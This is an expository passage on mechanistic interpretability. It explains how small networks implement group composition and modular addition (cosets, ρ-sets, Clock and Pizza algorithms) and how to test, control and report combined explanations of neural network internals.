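Suppose $y$ moves the object in place 5 to place $i$, and $x$ moves the object in place $j$ to place 1. The product $xy$ then moves the object in place 5 to place 1 exactly when $i=j$. One of their example neurons tests this condition. Places 1 to 5 have the values $t = 4, 2, 0, -2, -4$, with $L(x)=t_j$ and $R(y)=-t_i$. The neuron's input is $L(x)+R(y)=t_j-t_i$, which is zero only when $i=j$. $L$ is constant on right cosets and $R$ on left cosets.

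If the neuron is active, $i$ and $j$ differ, so the 24 permutations that move an object from place 5 to place 1 are all wrong. The output weights lower their scores. If $t_j-t_i$ is negative, the ReLU outputs zero, so a second neuron with the signs reversed is needed to detect the difference. Such pairs for all 25 combinations of starting place and destination are enough to identify any permutation.

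In 128 networks trained on $S_5$ and 100 trained on permutations of six objects, more than 99.2 percent of neurons were at least partly concentrated on the cosets of some subgroup. Reversing the sign of $L$ alone in the $S_5$ networks reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing the signs of both $L$ and $R$ left it at 100 percent. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value, which keeps the information the ReLU discards, lowered the loss from about $2\times10^{-6}$ to less than $10^{-12}$.

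Stander and colleagues also explained why the scores had looked like traces. The number of objects that $xy$ and $z$ send to the same destination is the trace of a 5×5 permutation matrix, which is always one more than the trace in the standard representation. A network that counts shared cosets can therefore produce the same scores, apart from a constant, as one that multiplies matrices, so comparing scores with traces cannot show which account is correct.

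The coset account was also incomplete. It did not determine which values a neuron should use. For example, it would allow $t_2$ to change from 2 to 3.9, because the difference $t_j-t_i$ would still be zero only when $i=j$, even though it would be nearly zero for places 1 and 2. It would also allow adding 1 to all five values, since this leaves every difference unchanged, but the values in trained networks always fit a single irreducible representation, which rules out such a shift. The account also placed few constraints on the output weights and left out the output bias.

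### Vectors that the group only rearranges

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found that the two accounts are connected by a ρ-set, a set of vectors that the matrices of a representation only rearrange. For permutations of three objects, the corners of an equilateral triangle form a ρ-set, because each permutation acts as a rotation or reflection that maps corners to corners. For the standard representation of $S_5$, the smallest ρ-set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, $v_1$ to $v_5$. If $x$ moves an object from place $k$ to place $m$, then $\rho(x)$ moves $v_k$ to $v_m$.

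The networks contain circuits with a neuron, or a group of neurons, for each ordered pair $(v,v')$ from a ρ-set. All the neurons in a circuit share one vector $q$. Up to scaling, the weights for a pair are

$$L(x)=v^\top\rho(x)\,q,\qquad R(y)=-q^\top\rho(y)\,v',\qquad U(z)=-v^\top\rho(z)\,v'$$

For the pair $(v_1,v_5)$, this gives $L(x)=q\cdot v_j$ and $R(y)=-q\cdot v_i$, which is the coset neuron again with $t_k=q\cdot v_k$. The five vectors sum to zero, so the values $t_k$ do too, which explains why networks never add a constant to them. The output weights are also fixed, at −0.8 for the 24 permutations that the neuron rules out and 0.2 for the others.

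Adding up all the neurons in a circuit gives the score of each answer:

$$f(z\mid x,y) = -\sum_{v,v'} v^\top\rho(z)v'\;\text{ReLU}\big[v^\top\rho(x)q-q^\top\rho(y)v'\big]$$

The matrices only rearrange the vectors, so we can relabel the terms of the sum and write

$$f(z\mid x,y) = -\sum_{v,v'} v^\top\rho(g)\,v'\;\text{ReLU}\big[q\cdot(v-v')\big],\qquad g=x^{-1}zy^{-1}$$

The inputs and the answer now appear only in $g$, which is the identity exactly when $z=xy$. Every input pair therefore gives the same scores in a different order.

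We can work out this list for $t=4,2,0,-2,-4$. If $g(k)$ is the place to which $g$ moves the object in place $k$, the score is

$$8-\sum_k \text{ReLU}\big(t_{g(k)}-t_k\big)$$

The correct answer scores 8 and the best wrong answer scores 6, whatever the inputs. If $g$ swaps places 1 and 2, the score is 6, and if it swaps places 1 and 5, the score is 0. The trace account is less detailed and gives these two answers equal scores, because both swaps leave three objects in place. A network can contain several circuits with different $q$, which may even out such differences.

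The ρ-sets also explain the puzzle about the two 4×4 representations. In the representation that includes the sign, odd permutations turn $v_k$ into the negative of one of the vectors, so the smallest ρ-set has ten vectors instead of five, and a complete circuit needs at least 100 neurons instead of 25. More generally, Wu and colleagues found that the order in which networks favour representations matches the size of the smallest ρ-set, not the size of the matrices. The output bias also matters because it cancels an unwanted term in the circuit for the sign representation.

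For a single embedding function, $L$ or $R$, the new description is equivalent to the two old observations together. Wu and colleagues prove that a function fits a single irreducible representation and is constant on cosets exactly when it comes from a ρ-set in this way. They add an account of how a neuron's input weights determine its output weights and how the neurons in a circuit fit together.

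### Turning the explanation into a proof

To test how complete the explanation is, Wu and colleagues used it to prove that a network gets at least a certain share of inputs right. Their program works as follows:

1. Assign each neuron to a representation and a ρ-set, and build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Run the idealised network on one input pair to find the margin between the correct answer and the best wrong one. The margin is the same for all other pairs.
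3. For every input pair, calculate an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than this limit. The real network must answer all of them correctly.

A wrong explanation cannot produce a false guarantee, because the third step measures how far the real network departs from the explanation. With $m$ neurons and a group of size $|G|$, running the network on every input takes time proportional to $m|G|^3$, while this program takes time proportional to $m|G|^2$.

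For 100 networks trained on $S_5$, running every input took 2.20 seconds on average and showed that the networks were 100 percent accurate. The proofs took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed 50.4 percent accuracy on average. The guarantee was close to 100 percent for about half the networks (at least 95 percent for 45 of them) and zero for the others.

Many of the failures revealed real gaps in the explanation. In some networks $q$ differed between neurons, and in others some pairs of vectors were missing. The 55 networks with neither problem had an average guarantee of 91.7 percent. Wu and colleagues therefore claim to understand only about half of the networks.

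A similar program based on the coset account guaranteed nothing for any network. This is weak evidence against the account, because a proof has to cover the worst case for everything an explanation leaves open, and the authors acknowledge that they may have been too pessimistic. But they also found that the evidence for the account was weaker than it looked, because when they repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not be using the coset mechanism, the results went in the same direction.

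### The Clock and the Pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives two accounts of modular addition. Both begin by mapping each number $x$ to a point on a circle, $E_x=(\cos wx,\sin wx)$, where $w=2\pi k/p$ for modulus $p$ and a frequency $k$.

The Clock algorithm adds the two angles. This requires multiplying coordinates, as in $\cos w(x+y)=\cos wx\cos wy-\sin wx\sin wy$. The score of answer $z$ is

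$$Q_{\text{Clock}}=\cos\big(w(x+y-z)\big)$$

The Pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint of the two vectors:

$$\frac{E_x+E_y}{2}=\cos\frac{w(x-y)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(x+y)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(x+y)}{2}\right)$$

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. To find the sum, the network has to double the midpoint's angle, which it can do approximately with absolute values because $|\cos s|-|\sin s|\approx\cos 2s$. Two ReLUs are enough to compute an absolute value. The resulting score has an extra factor:

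$$Q_{\text{Pizza}}=\left|\cos\frac{w(x-y)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(x+y-z)\big)$$

The factor shrinks as the inputs move apart on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, these three pairs all add up to 8:

| Inputs | Angle between them | Clock score for 8 | Pizza score for 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 6 | 120° | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 7 | 180° | 1 | 0 |

The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, as is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so a single Pizza cannot distinguish their sums.

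The Clock and Pizza explanations describe differently trained networks, so they do not contradict each other. Zhong and colleagues trained both networks on addition modulo 59. Model A, a transformer whose attention was fixed to be uniform, used the Pizza algorithm. Model B, with ordinary attention, used the Clock. When the researchers kept only one of Model A's circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in the model's scores and the Clock formula about 75 percent.

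Model A runs several Pizzas in parallel at different frequencies, so that one can succeed where another fails. Accuracy was 32.8 percent with one circle and 91.4 percent with three. Zhong and colleagues suggest that some networks may combine Clocks with Pizzas.

Neither algorithm covers every network. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, only 34.31 percent of the one-layer transformers that learned modular addition had circular embeddings. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls the circular arrangement a robust regularity across studies of modular addition.

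### An approximate Chinese Remainder algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one scheme, modelled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number modulo 91 from its remainders modulo 7 and 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number belongs to the cosets $\{3,10,17,\dots\}$ and $\{10,23,36,\dots\}$, which have only 10 in common.

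A prime modulus such as 59 has no cosets of this kind, but a wave can group numbers approximately. Model A, for example, used frequency 17. At this frequency, moving from $x$ to $x+7$ changes the angle by $17\times7/59$ turns, which is two full turns plus $1/59$ of a turn. A neuron with this frequency that responds most strongly to 10 therefore responds almost as strongly to 3 and 17. The paper calls such a group of neighbours an approximate coset.

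A second frequency groups the numbers differently. For frequency 3, the neighbours of 10 are 30 and 49. If the correct answer is 10, 17 scores 0.99 on the first frequency but −0.62 on the second, for a total of 0.38, while 10 scores a total of 2.

The number of frequencies needed grows only logarithmically with the modulus. For modulus 59, the paper's theorem shows that four random frequencies are enough to give the correct answer a lead of at least 0.4 with probability at least one half.

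The paper tested this in MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. The number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically with the modulus, as predicted, except in an MLP with a single hidden layer and no trained embeddings, where it was about half the modulus. Across many training settings, replacing first-layer neurons with simple sums of waves left accuracy at 100 percent, although later transformer layers needed an extra type of wave. With modulus 66, which has exact cosets, networks tended to learn frequencies that match those cosets.

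This is good evidence that many networks combine a few waves, but weaker evidence for the explanation based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Even with a composite modulus, networks often learned only one frequency that matched exact cosets, along with others that did not. The Clock formula, summed over several frequencies, already predicts that the waves will agree only on the correct answer. The new explanation mainly adds the number of frequencies and the preference for exact cosets. The paper conjectures that approximate cosets will also appear in networks trained on other groups, but its experiments cover only modular addition.

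Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make a stronger claim, that the Clock does not arise in practice. They model each first-layer neuron's input as $\cos(wx+\phi)+\cos(wy+\phi')$. If $\phi=\phi'$, this equals

$$\cos\phi\,(\cos wx+\cos wy)-\sin\phi\,(\sin wx+\sin wy)$$

so all neurons with one frequency depend only on the sum of the two embedding vectors, as in the Pizza algorithm. If the two phases are independent, the neurons keep both positions on the circle separately. In hundreds of trained networks, the phases nearly matched in transformers with either kind of attention. Even in a trained Clock network published by Zhong and colleagues, two dimensions captured more than 99 percent of the variance in the neurons' inputs for one frequency, and they formed the Pizza's disc.

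This result undermines the original description of how the Clock network adds angles, but the two networks still differ. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, Model A failed at particular values of $x-y$, while Model B's accuracy did not depend on $x-y$. A disc shared by both networks does not by itself explain this difference. Later steps in Model B may compensate for the factor that weakens the Pizza's scores.

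### Predicting what training will find

The accounts so far describe networks after training. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive part of the same structure from the training process. They prove that, for any finite group, each neuron almost surely converges to one irreducible representation and its complex conjugate.

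Their theorem also explains two patterns that Wu and colleagues had found by inspecting trained weights. If we write a neuron's functions as $L(x)=\text{tr}(\rho(x)A)$, $R(y)=\text{tr}(\rho(y)B)$ and $U(z)=\text{tr}(\rho(z)C)$, then training makes each of the matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ an outer product of two vectors, and makes $C$ proportional to $BA$. The theorem does not show that these vectors belong to a ρ-set, so it does not explain why neurons are constant on cosets.

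For modular addition, He and colleagues also prove that the frequency that starts out strongest in a neuron almost surely comes to dominate it, and that the frequencies and phases spread out evenly across the network. If the two input phases are independent, averaging over them leaves a score proportional to $\cos(w(x+y-z))$. This is the Clock formula, although no neuron multiplies coordinates. So showing that a network's scores match the formula is not enough to identify its algorithm.

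The theory assumes training on the complete table, small scores early in training, and neurons that square their input instead of applying a ReLU. It also gives each input its own embedding. It therefore does not settle what the transformers in the Clock and Pizza experiments do.

### Why unification was possible

The rival accounts of permutation networks described the same neurons, so no one had to translate between latents and neurons or between two dictionaries. Mathematicians had also classified the candidate subgroups and representations. $S_5$ has 156 subgroups, so Stander and colleagues could compare every neuron with every subgroup. Any function on a group splits into perpendicular components, one for each irreducible representation, so Chughtai and colleagues could measure how much of a neuron each representation explained. There is no comparable list of the variables a language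 model might use to represent irony or refuse a request.

Access to all the weights mattered because the missing structure was in the relations between neurons. Wu and colleagues used earlier work on modular addition to guess that $C$ was proportional to $BA$, then checked this in every neuron. Studying only a network's inputs and outputs would not have revealed that all the neurons in a circuit share the vector $q$.

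Finally, the tasks are small enough to check exhaustively. Running all 14,400 inputs takes about two seconds, so Wu and colleagues knew that the networks with a guarantee of zero were accurate. They could therefore attribute the low guarantees to the explanation or the proof and look for what was missing. Nobody can run every possible input through a language model, so a weak guarantee there could mean either that the explanation is incomplete or that the model makes mistakes.

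### What a general explanation can lose

A more general explanation can replace a narrower one without loss if it implies the narrower one's correct predictions. The ρ-set account does this where it applies, since it implies both that neurons are constant on cosets and that they fit a single representation. It also adds predictions about the output weights. But Wu and colleagues found both of the older patterns in all the networks they examined, including those that the ρ-set account does not explain. For those networks, we should keep the older observations, without the claim that either one is the whole mechanism.

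The approximate Chinese Remainder scheme covers many architectures because it doesn't specify how a network computes its waves, but this also means it cannot predict which pairs of inputs a network will find difficult. The Pizza formula predicts that Model A will have trouble with pairs on opposite sides of a circle, and experiments confirmed this. Both descriptions can be right, because one algorithm can be implemented in several ways, but predicting Model A's errors requires the Pizza formula. A combined explanation can use the general scheme to describe what the networks share and the Pizza formula to describe Model A in more detail.

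## Testing and reporting a combined explanation

A combined explanation includes a rule for how its parts fit together, and testing the parts separately does not test that rule. In the earlier pair, neurons compute whether a subject is plural, and a "plural subject" latent leads to a plural verb. If the neurons affect the verb only through that latent, then swapping the neurons' activations while holding the latent fixed should leave the verb unchanged. Neither explanation alone predicts this, because the first does not cover the verb and the second does not cover the neurons.

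Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, define a quantity called co-explanation that measures this kind of gain. For an explanation $E$ and results $x_1, \dots, x_n$, it is

$$\log\frac{P(x_1,\dots,x_n\mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i\mid E)}$$

Suppose we ablate the neurons while the network processes a new kind of sentence, and the latent and the verb each have a 1/2 chance of changing. If the two explanations are unconnected, the probability that both change is 1/4. If a combined explanation says the verb changes exactly when the latent does, the probability is 1/2. When both change, the co-explanation is $\log_2(0.5/0.25) = 1$ bit for the combined explanation and zero for the unconnected pair. But a change in only one of them would refute the combined explanation.

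### Why a higher score proves little

Combining explanations usually raises the score even if they are unrelated. Suppose several explanations each pass on 60 percent of inputs, independently. If we see the results first and then choose an explanation that passed for each input, two explanations cover 84 percent of inputs and five cover 99 percent. Adding units to a circuit or exceptions to a rule usually raises the score too.

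An explanation can also score high because it claims very little. The extreme case is the trivial model described earlier, which Pîslar and colleagues call "trivially faithful" and which has no intermediate steps to get wrong. Each added variable is another chance to be wrong, so an IIA means little unless it is reported with the explanation's strength and a list of the intermediate steps it covers.

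We can test a combination more fairly in four steps:

1. Write down predictions that neither part makes, then test them.
2. Test the combination on inputs and kinds of intervention that played no part in fitting it.
3. Compare it with the best single explanation of the same size.
4. Repeat the whole procedure on networks with random weights.

### New predictions and held-out interventions

The best new predictions usually involve both parts in the same run. For example, we can swap a variable from each part. In the small XOR network discussed earlier, two mappings passed every test that swapped one variable, but swapping two at once showed that both mappings were wrong.

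For the second step, we should hold out whole inputs. If we held out a random fifth of the pairs from the 64 Boolean inputs discussed earlier, nearly every input would still appear in the fitting data. We can instead hold out 13 inputs, fit on the 2,601 pairs among the other 51, and test on the 169 pairs in which both inputs are new.

Held-out inputs that closely resemble the fitting data may not be enough to test a combined explanation. Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps scored perfectly on random language models even with a held-out test set, and the problem appeared only when the test used unfamiliar names. The held-out set should differ from the fitting data in some way that is irrelevant under the explanation, such as the names or the sentence template.

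The number of interventions we need depends on how rare the failures are. If an explanation fails on a share $p$ of interventions, the chance that $n$ random interventions reveal no failure is $(1-p)^n$. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure, we need about $3/p$ interventions. The exact number is 29 if the explanation fails 10 percent of the time and 299 if it fails 1 percent of the time.

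Méloux and colleagues checked this relationship on transformers that a compiler had built to rank the tokens in a sequence. The wrong explanation they tested failed only when the first token was the smallest, which happens in one of every $\ell$ sequences of length $\ell$. The number of interventions they needed grew in proportion to $\ell$, as expected.

### Comparison at equal size

The third step requires a measure of size, and counting units can be unfair when the units differ. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, so we can name one with about 15 bits. A latent takes about as many bits if we treat its dictionary as given, but otherwise we also have to specify its decoder direction, which has 768 numbers. Error terms, the rule for choosing between explanations and the dimensions of the alignment map also add to the size. Since no single measure is clearly right, it helps to use more than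 one when plotting score against size for the combination and for each part.

We can also ask whether each exception is worth its cost. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation hard to vary if no small edit improves

$$\log P(\text{data}\mid E) - k(E)$$

where $k$ is the explanation's complexity. Suppose an explanation predicts the results of 1,000 swaps, giving each prediction a probability of 90 percent, and 100 predictions are wrong. Correcting one of them raises the first term by about 3.2 bits, but naming that swap as an exception takes about 10 bits. Patching failures one at a time therefore makes the explanation worse by this measure. A rule that corrects 50 failures raises the first term by about 158 bits, so it is worth adding if we can state it in fewer.

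### Controls on random networks

A random network has learned nothing, so if a method finds explanations there that are as good as those it finds in a trained network, their quality is not evidence that they reflect training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran this control for SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). They trained SAEs on the original models, on the models at the start of training, and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In another control, they gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared.

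A language model described 100 latents from each SAE and then used the descriptions to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the latent. In the largest Pythia model, scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control with inconsistent embeddings scored near chance. Reconstruction measures were also often similar for trained and random networks. In the smallest models, the descriptions scored lower for random networks than for trained ones.

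Heap and colleagues found that latents in trained and random models differed in how widely their activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, while most latents in random models kept responding to one token or a few. A latent that responds to a single word is easy to describe, and it can appear without any training because a random network still carries information about its input. A good description is therefore weak evidence that a latent belongs in an explanation of what the model learned.

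We can also randomise the tool instead of the network. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with either the encoder or the decoder directions fixed at random values. In a third version, the decoder directions had to stay within a cosine of 0.8 of their random starting values. These baselines came close to ordinary SAEs:

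| Measure | Baseline | Ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of automatic descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts in a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one attribute without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third version is not completely random, since each direction can turn by up to 37 degrees. Even so, because partly random dictionaries score this close, a 0.02 gain from combining two dictionaries, compared with either one alone, is only weak evidence that the combination is better.

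The control for a combined explanation has to repeat every step that involved a choice, including matching latents, choosing groups of inputs and fitting the alignment map. If we repeat these steps on 19 random networks and the trained network scores better than all of them, luck alone would produce that result 5 percent of the time. Some scores can't be used this way. For example, we can't measure how much of a random network's language ability a reconstruction preserves, because a random network has none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a test of this kind but calls passing it "a low bar". The test can show that an explanation depends on training, but a wrong explanation of a trained network may also pass.

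### Measures tested against known answers

To test whether a measure can distinguish correct explanations from broken ones, we need systems whose correct explanations we already know. Méloux and colleagues built ten, including simulated gases, predators and prey, logic circuits, a processor and a compiled transformer. For each, they wrote a correct explanation and several broken ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, they wanted measures to give correct explanations an error of at most 0.10 and broken ones an error of at least 0.15.

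Measures that compared only outputs, or only what information the two systems contained, did not reliably separate the two groups. The best results came from the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE), which Méloux and colleagues introduced. In the notation used earlier for exact transformations,

$$\text{CAE} = \mathbb E_{x,i}\Big[D\big(H_{\omega(i)}(\delta(x)),\ \tau(N_i(x))\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ measures the disagreement between the explanation's prediction and the translated state of the system. The interventions can set several variables at once. They can also disturb variables outside the alignment map, which should have no effect if the explanation was right to leave them out.

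Méloux and colleagues then tested six specific errors. This table shows which measures detected each one:

| Error in the explanation | IIA | CAE, mapped variables only | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| It omits a resource that affects the number of prey | No | No | Yes |
| It omits a backup path that is active only when two unmapped variables differ | No | No | Yes |
| It gives an intermediate value as $3x$ when it is $2x$, and a later step compensates | No | Yes | Yes |
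| It says $m$ causes $y$, when $x$ causes both separately | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It has a wrong threshold that matters only for a value no input produces | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It says $x$ causes $y$ directly, when $x$ acts through $m$ | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows matter most for combined explanations, because two partial explanations together still leave out most of a network. But only two of the ten main systems had any unmapped variables, so most of the evidence for disturbing such variables comes from these small constructed cases.

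The third error depends on the alignment map. The system computes $m = 2x$ and then $m + 3$, while the explanation computes $m = 3x$ and then $\tfrac23m + 3$. If the map could multiply $m$ by 1.5, the two would describe the same computation. The explanation is wrong only because the map requires the two values of $m$ to be equal.

Some of the IIA results are surprising. Swapping values between ordinary inputs cannot produce a value that no input produces, so IIA should miss the wrong threshold, but swapping $m$ should expose the error in the last row. The benchmark's version of IIA therefore seems to differ from the usual one, and its poor ranking may not apply to the usual version. The benchmark also contains no trained neural network, and Méloux and colleagues wrote the alignment maps by hand. They acknowledge that a sufficiently contorted map could still pass.

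#### Recovering known units

Other tests check whether a decomposition finds the right units. In their work on sanity checks, Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four types of SAE with the right number of latents and the right sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, all four types explained about 71 percent of the variance. But TopK SAEs recovered 43 percent of the true features, and the other three types recovered 7 to 9 percent, mostly the most common ones.

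When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. One of the other types explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered only three of the 3,200 features. We therefore cannot infer from good reconstruction that a dictionary contains the true features, even when they exist and the dictionary has room for all of them.

The sparse language model described earlier allows a more realistic test because Korznikov and colleagues know exactly which vectors each layer adds up. The transcoder matched those vectors much better than the SAE did, and it also did so at other sparsity levels and with other types of sparsity. Yet the SAE's normalised reconstruction error was only 0.038, compared with 0.01 for the transcoder. Reconstruction error ranked the two methods correctly here, but the SAE's low error misleadingly suggested that it had recovered more of the vectors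 than it had.

The model's neurons are also easier to describe than ordinary ones, with a score of 0.866 compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons retained 95 percent of the probability of "eat", and ablating them reduced it to about a fifth. In 14 of 15 further prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons also retained at least 95 percent. These results show that the circuits can be small, but not that circuit faithfulness identifies the true circuit, because the researchers know the model's units but not which of them belong in each circuit.

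### What makes one explanation better than another

If several explanations pass these tests, we still have to choose among them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi first require that an explanation be about the model itself, refer to things that exist inside it, give a step-by-step causal account, and make predictions that could turn out wrong. They then compare explanations by criteria from the philosophy of science:

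| Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The probability the explanation gives to the results used to build it |
| Fruitfulness | The probability it gives to results obtained afterwards |
| Precision | How narrowly it limits the results it expects |
| Unification | How much co-explanation it can be expected to provide |
| Consistency | Whether it is free of contradictions |
| Simplicity | The number of things it refers to, the length of its description, or the shortest program that produces it |
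| Hard to vary | Whether small edits make it worse |
| Lawfulness | Whether it uses general principles about neural networks |

They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important. They rate proofs of accuracy more highly than research on circuits, which they find neglects unification because it usually studies each circuit separately. Combining explanations is one way to address this neglect.

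Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard these criteria as signs that an explanation is true. This is convincing for fruitfulness, since a false explanation is unlikely to keep making correct new predictions. The case for simplicity is weaker. In the network that computes $y = 2a$, the direction explanation is simpler and more convenient than the neuron explanation, but both are true. The different measures of simplicity can also rank explanations differently, so we should say which one we used.

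### Treating the unit as a hypothesis

Hu and colleagues focus on the inferences that lead to an explanation, and propose six principles, numbered from zero:

- P0: What we find depends on how we measure it.
- P1: The unit of explanation is itself a hypothesis.
- P2: A network may represent information that it does not use.
- P3: Showing that a component matters does not show what it does.
- P4: Knowing what each component does does not show how they depend on one another.
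- P5: We should look for what stays the same across conditions, and then reconsider the unit.

We can test a unit by looking at the levels above and below it. If we think one neuron carries a variable, we can check whether the variable is still readable from the rest of the layer. Hu and colleagues cite studies of the prefrontal cortex in which a variable was still readable even after researchers excluded every neuron selective for it. If we think a subspace carries the variable, we can check whether a few neurons are enough.

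The fourth principle is especially relevant to combinations. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice preparing to move, in which activity in both hemispheres of one brain area predicted the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one hemisphere, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the delay preceding the movement ended. Each hemisphere could apparently maintain the plan and help restore it in the other. Separate explanations of the two hemispheres would have missed their ability to restore the plan in each other.

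We can apply the last principle by repeating the analysis with new seeds, dictionaries and prompts. If individual latents change but the subspace they span does not, the combined explanation should use the subspace. Hu and colleagues also cite evidence that an algorithm can stay fairly constant across training and model size while the components that carry it out change. But a result can also stay constant because of the method, as when one search method returns similar circuits for unrelated tasks. A result is more convincing if different methods agree on it and it is absent from random networks.

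### A reporting form

A short report can give readers enough information to check a combined explanation. The right-hand column of this form describes the small network $y = \text{ReLU}(a+b) + \text{ReLU}(a-b)$, with $u$ and $v$ measured before the ReLUs.

| Entry | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Type, layer and position relative to the nonlinearity; for latents, the dictionary and seed | The directions $u$ and $v$, and the two neurons |
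| Inputs | Where each explanation applies, and how to choose after an intervention | $y=\sqrt2\,u$ if $u\ge\lvert v\rvert$; the active neuron's value if $\lvert u\rvert<\lvert v\rvert$; otherwise 0. Choose again after each swap |
| Alignment map | The class of maps, the number of dimensions and the fitting data | $a=u/\sqrt2$ and $b=v/\sqrt2$, with no fitting |
| Interventions | Kinds and numbers, held-out results and scores of the controls | Swaps of $u$, $v$ and each neuron's input, alone or together; every prediction is exact |
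| Unexplained remainder | Error terms, failed interventions and untested parts of the network | None |
| Surviving rivals | Other explanations that pass, and what could separate them | Adding the two neurons' values on every input; this is a redescription, so nothing could |

The last entry shows that the combination fails the comparison at equal size, because it needs three rules to cover every input and the neuron explanation needs only one. We should use the neuron explanation as the general account and keep $y = 2a$ as a shortcut where $a \ge \lvert b\rvert$.

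For a language model, the remainder will usually be the longest entry. In it, we should report the score with and without the error terms, how many inputs the explanation failed on, and which ones. Under surviving rivals, we should include explanations we could not rule out because the necessary intervention required too many resources or we did not know how to make it.

### Leaving two explanations side by side

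Sometimes the best result is two separate explanations. We should leave them separate in any of these cases:

- The translation between their units works on the fitting data but not on new inputs.
- The combination makes no successful prediction beyond those of its parts.
- The explanations come from different models, and nobody has traced both in one model.
- They are rivals, and no intervention we can make separates them.

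Two explanations may both be right, but readers need to know why we kept both. Each explanation should have its own form, followed by a statement of how the two are related, such as "redescriptions under rotation", "different inputs" or "undecided". If we tried to connect them, we should report what we tried and how it failed. If they are rivals and we can't yet decide between them, we should describe an intervention for which their predictions differ, even if nobody can run it yet.

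We also should not add the two explanations' scores. If one explanation holds on 60 percent of inputs and the other on 50 percent, at least one of them holds on anywhere from 60 to 100 percent. To find the actual figure, we have to test both on the same inputs. We can then report the shares on which both hold, only one holds and neither holds. The share on which at least one holds measures only coverage, because without a rule for choosing between the explanations in advance, we do not know which one to use on a new input.
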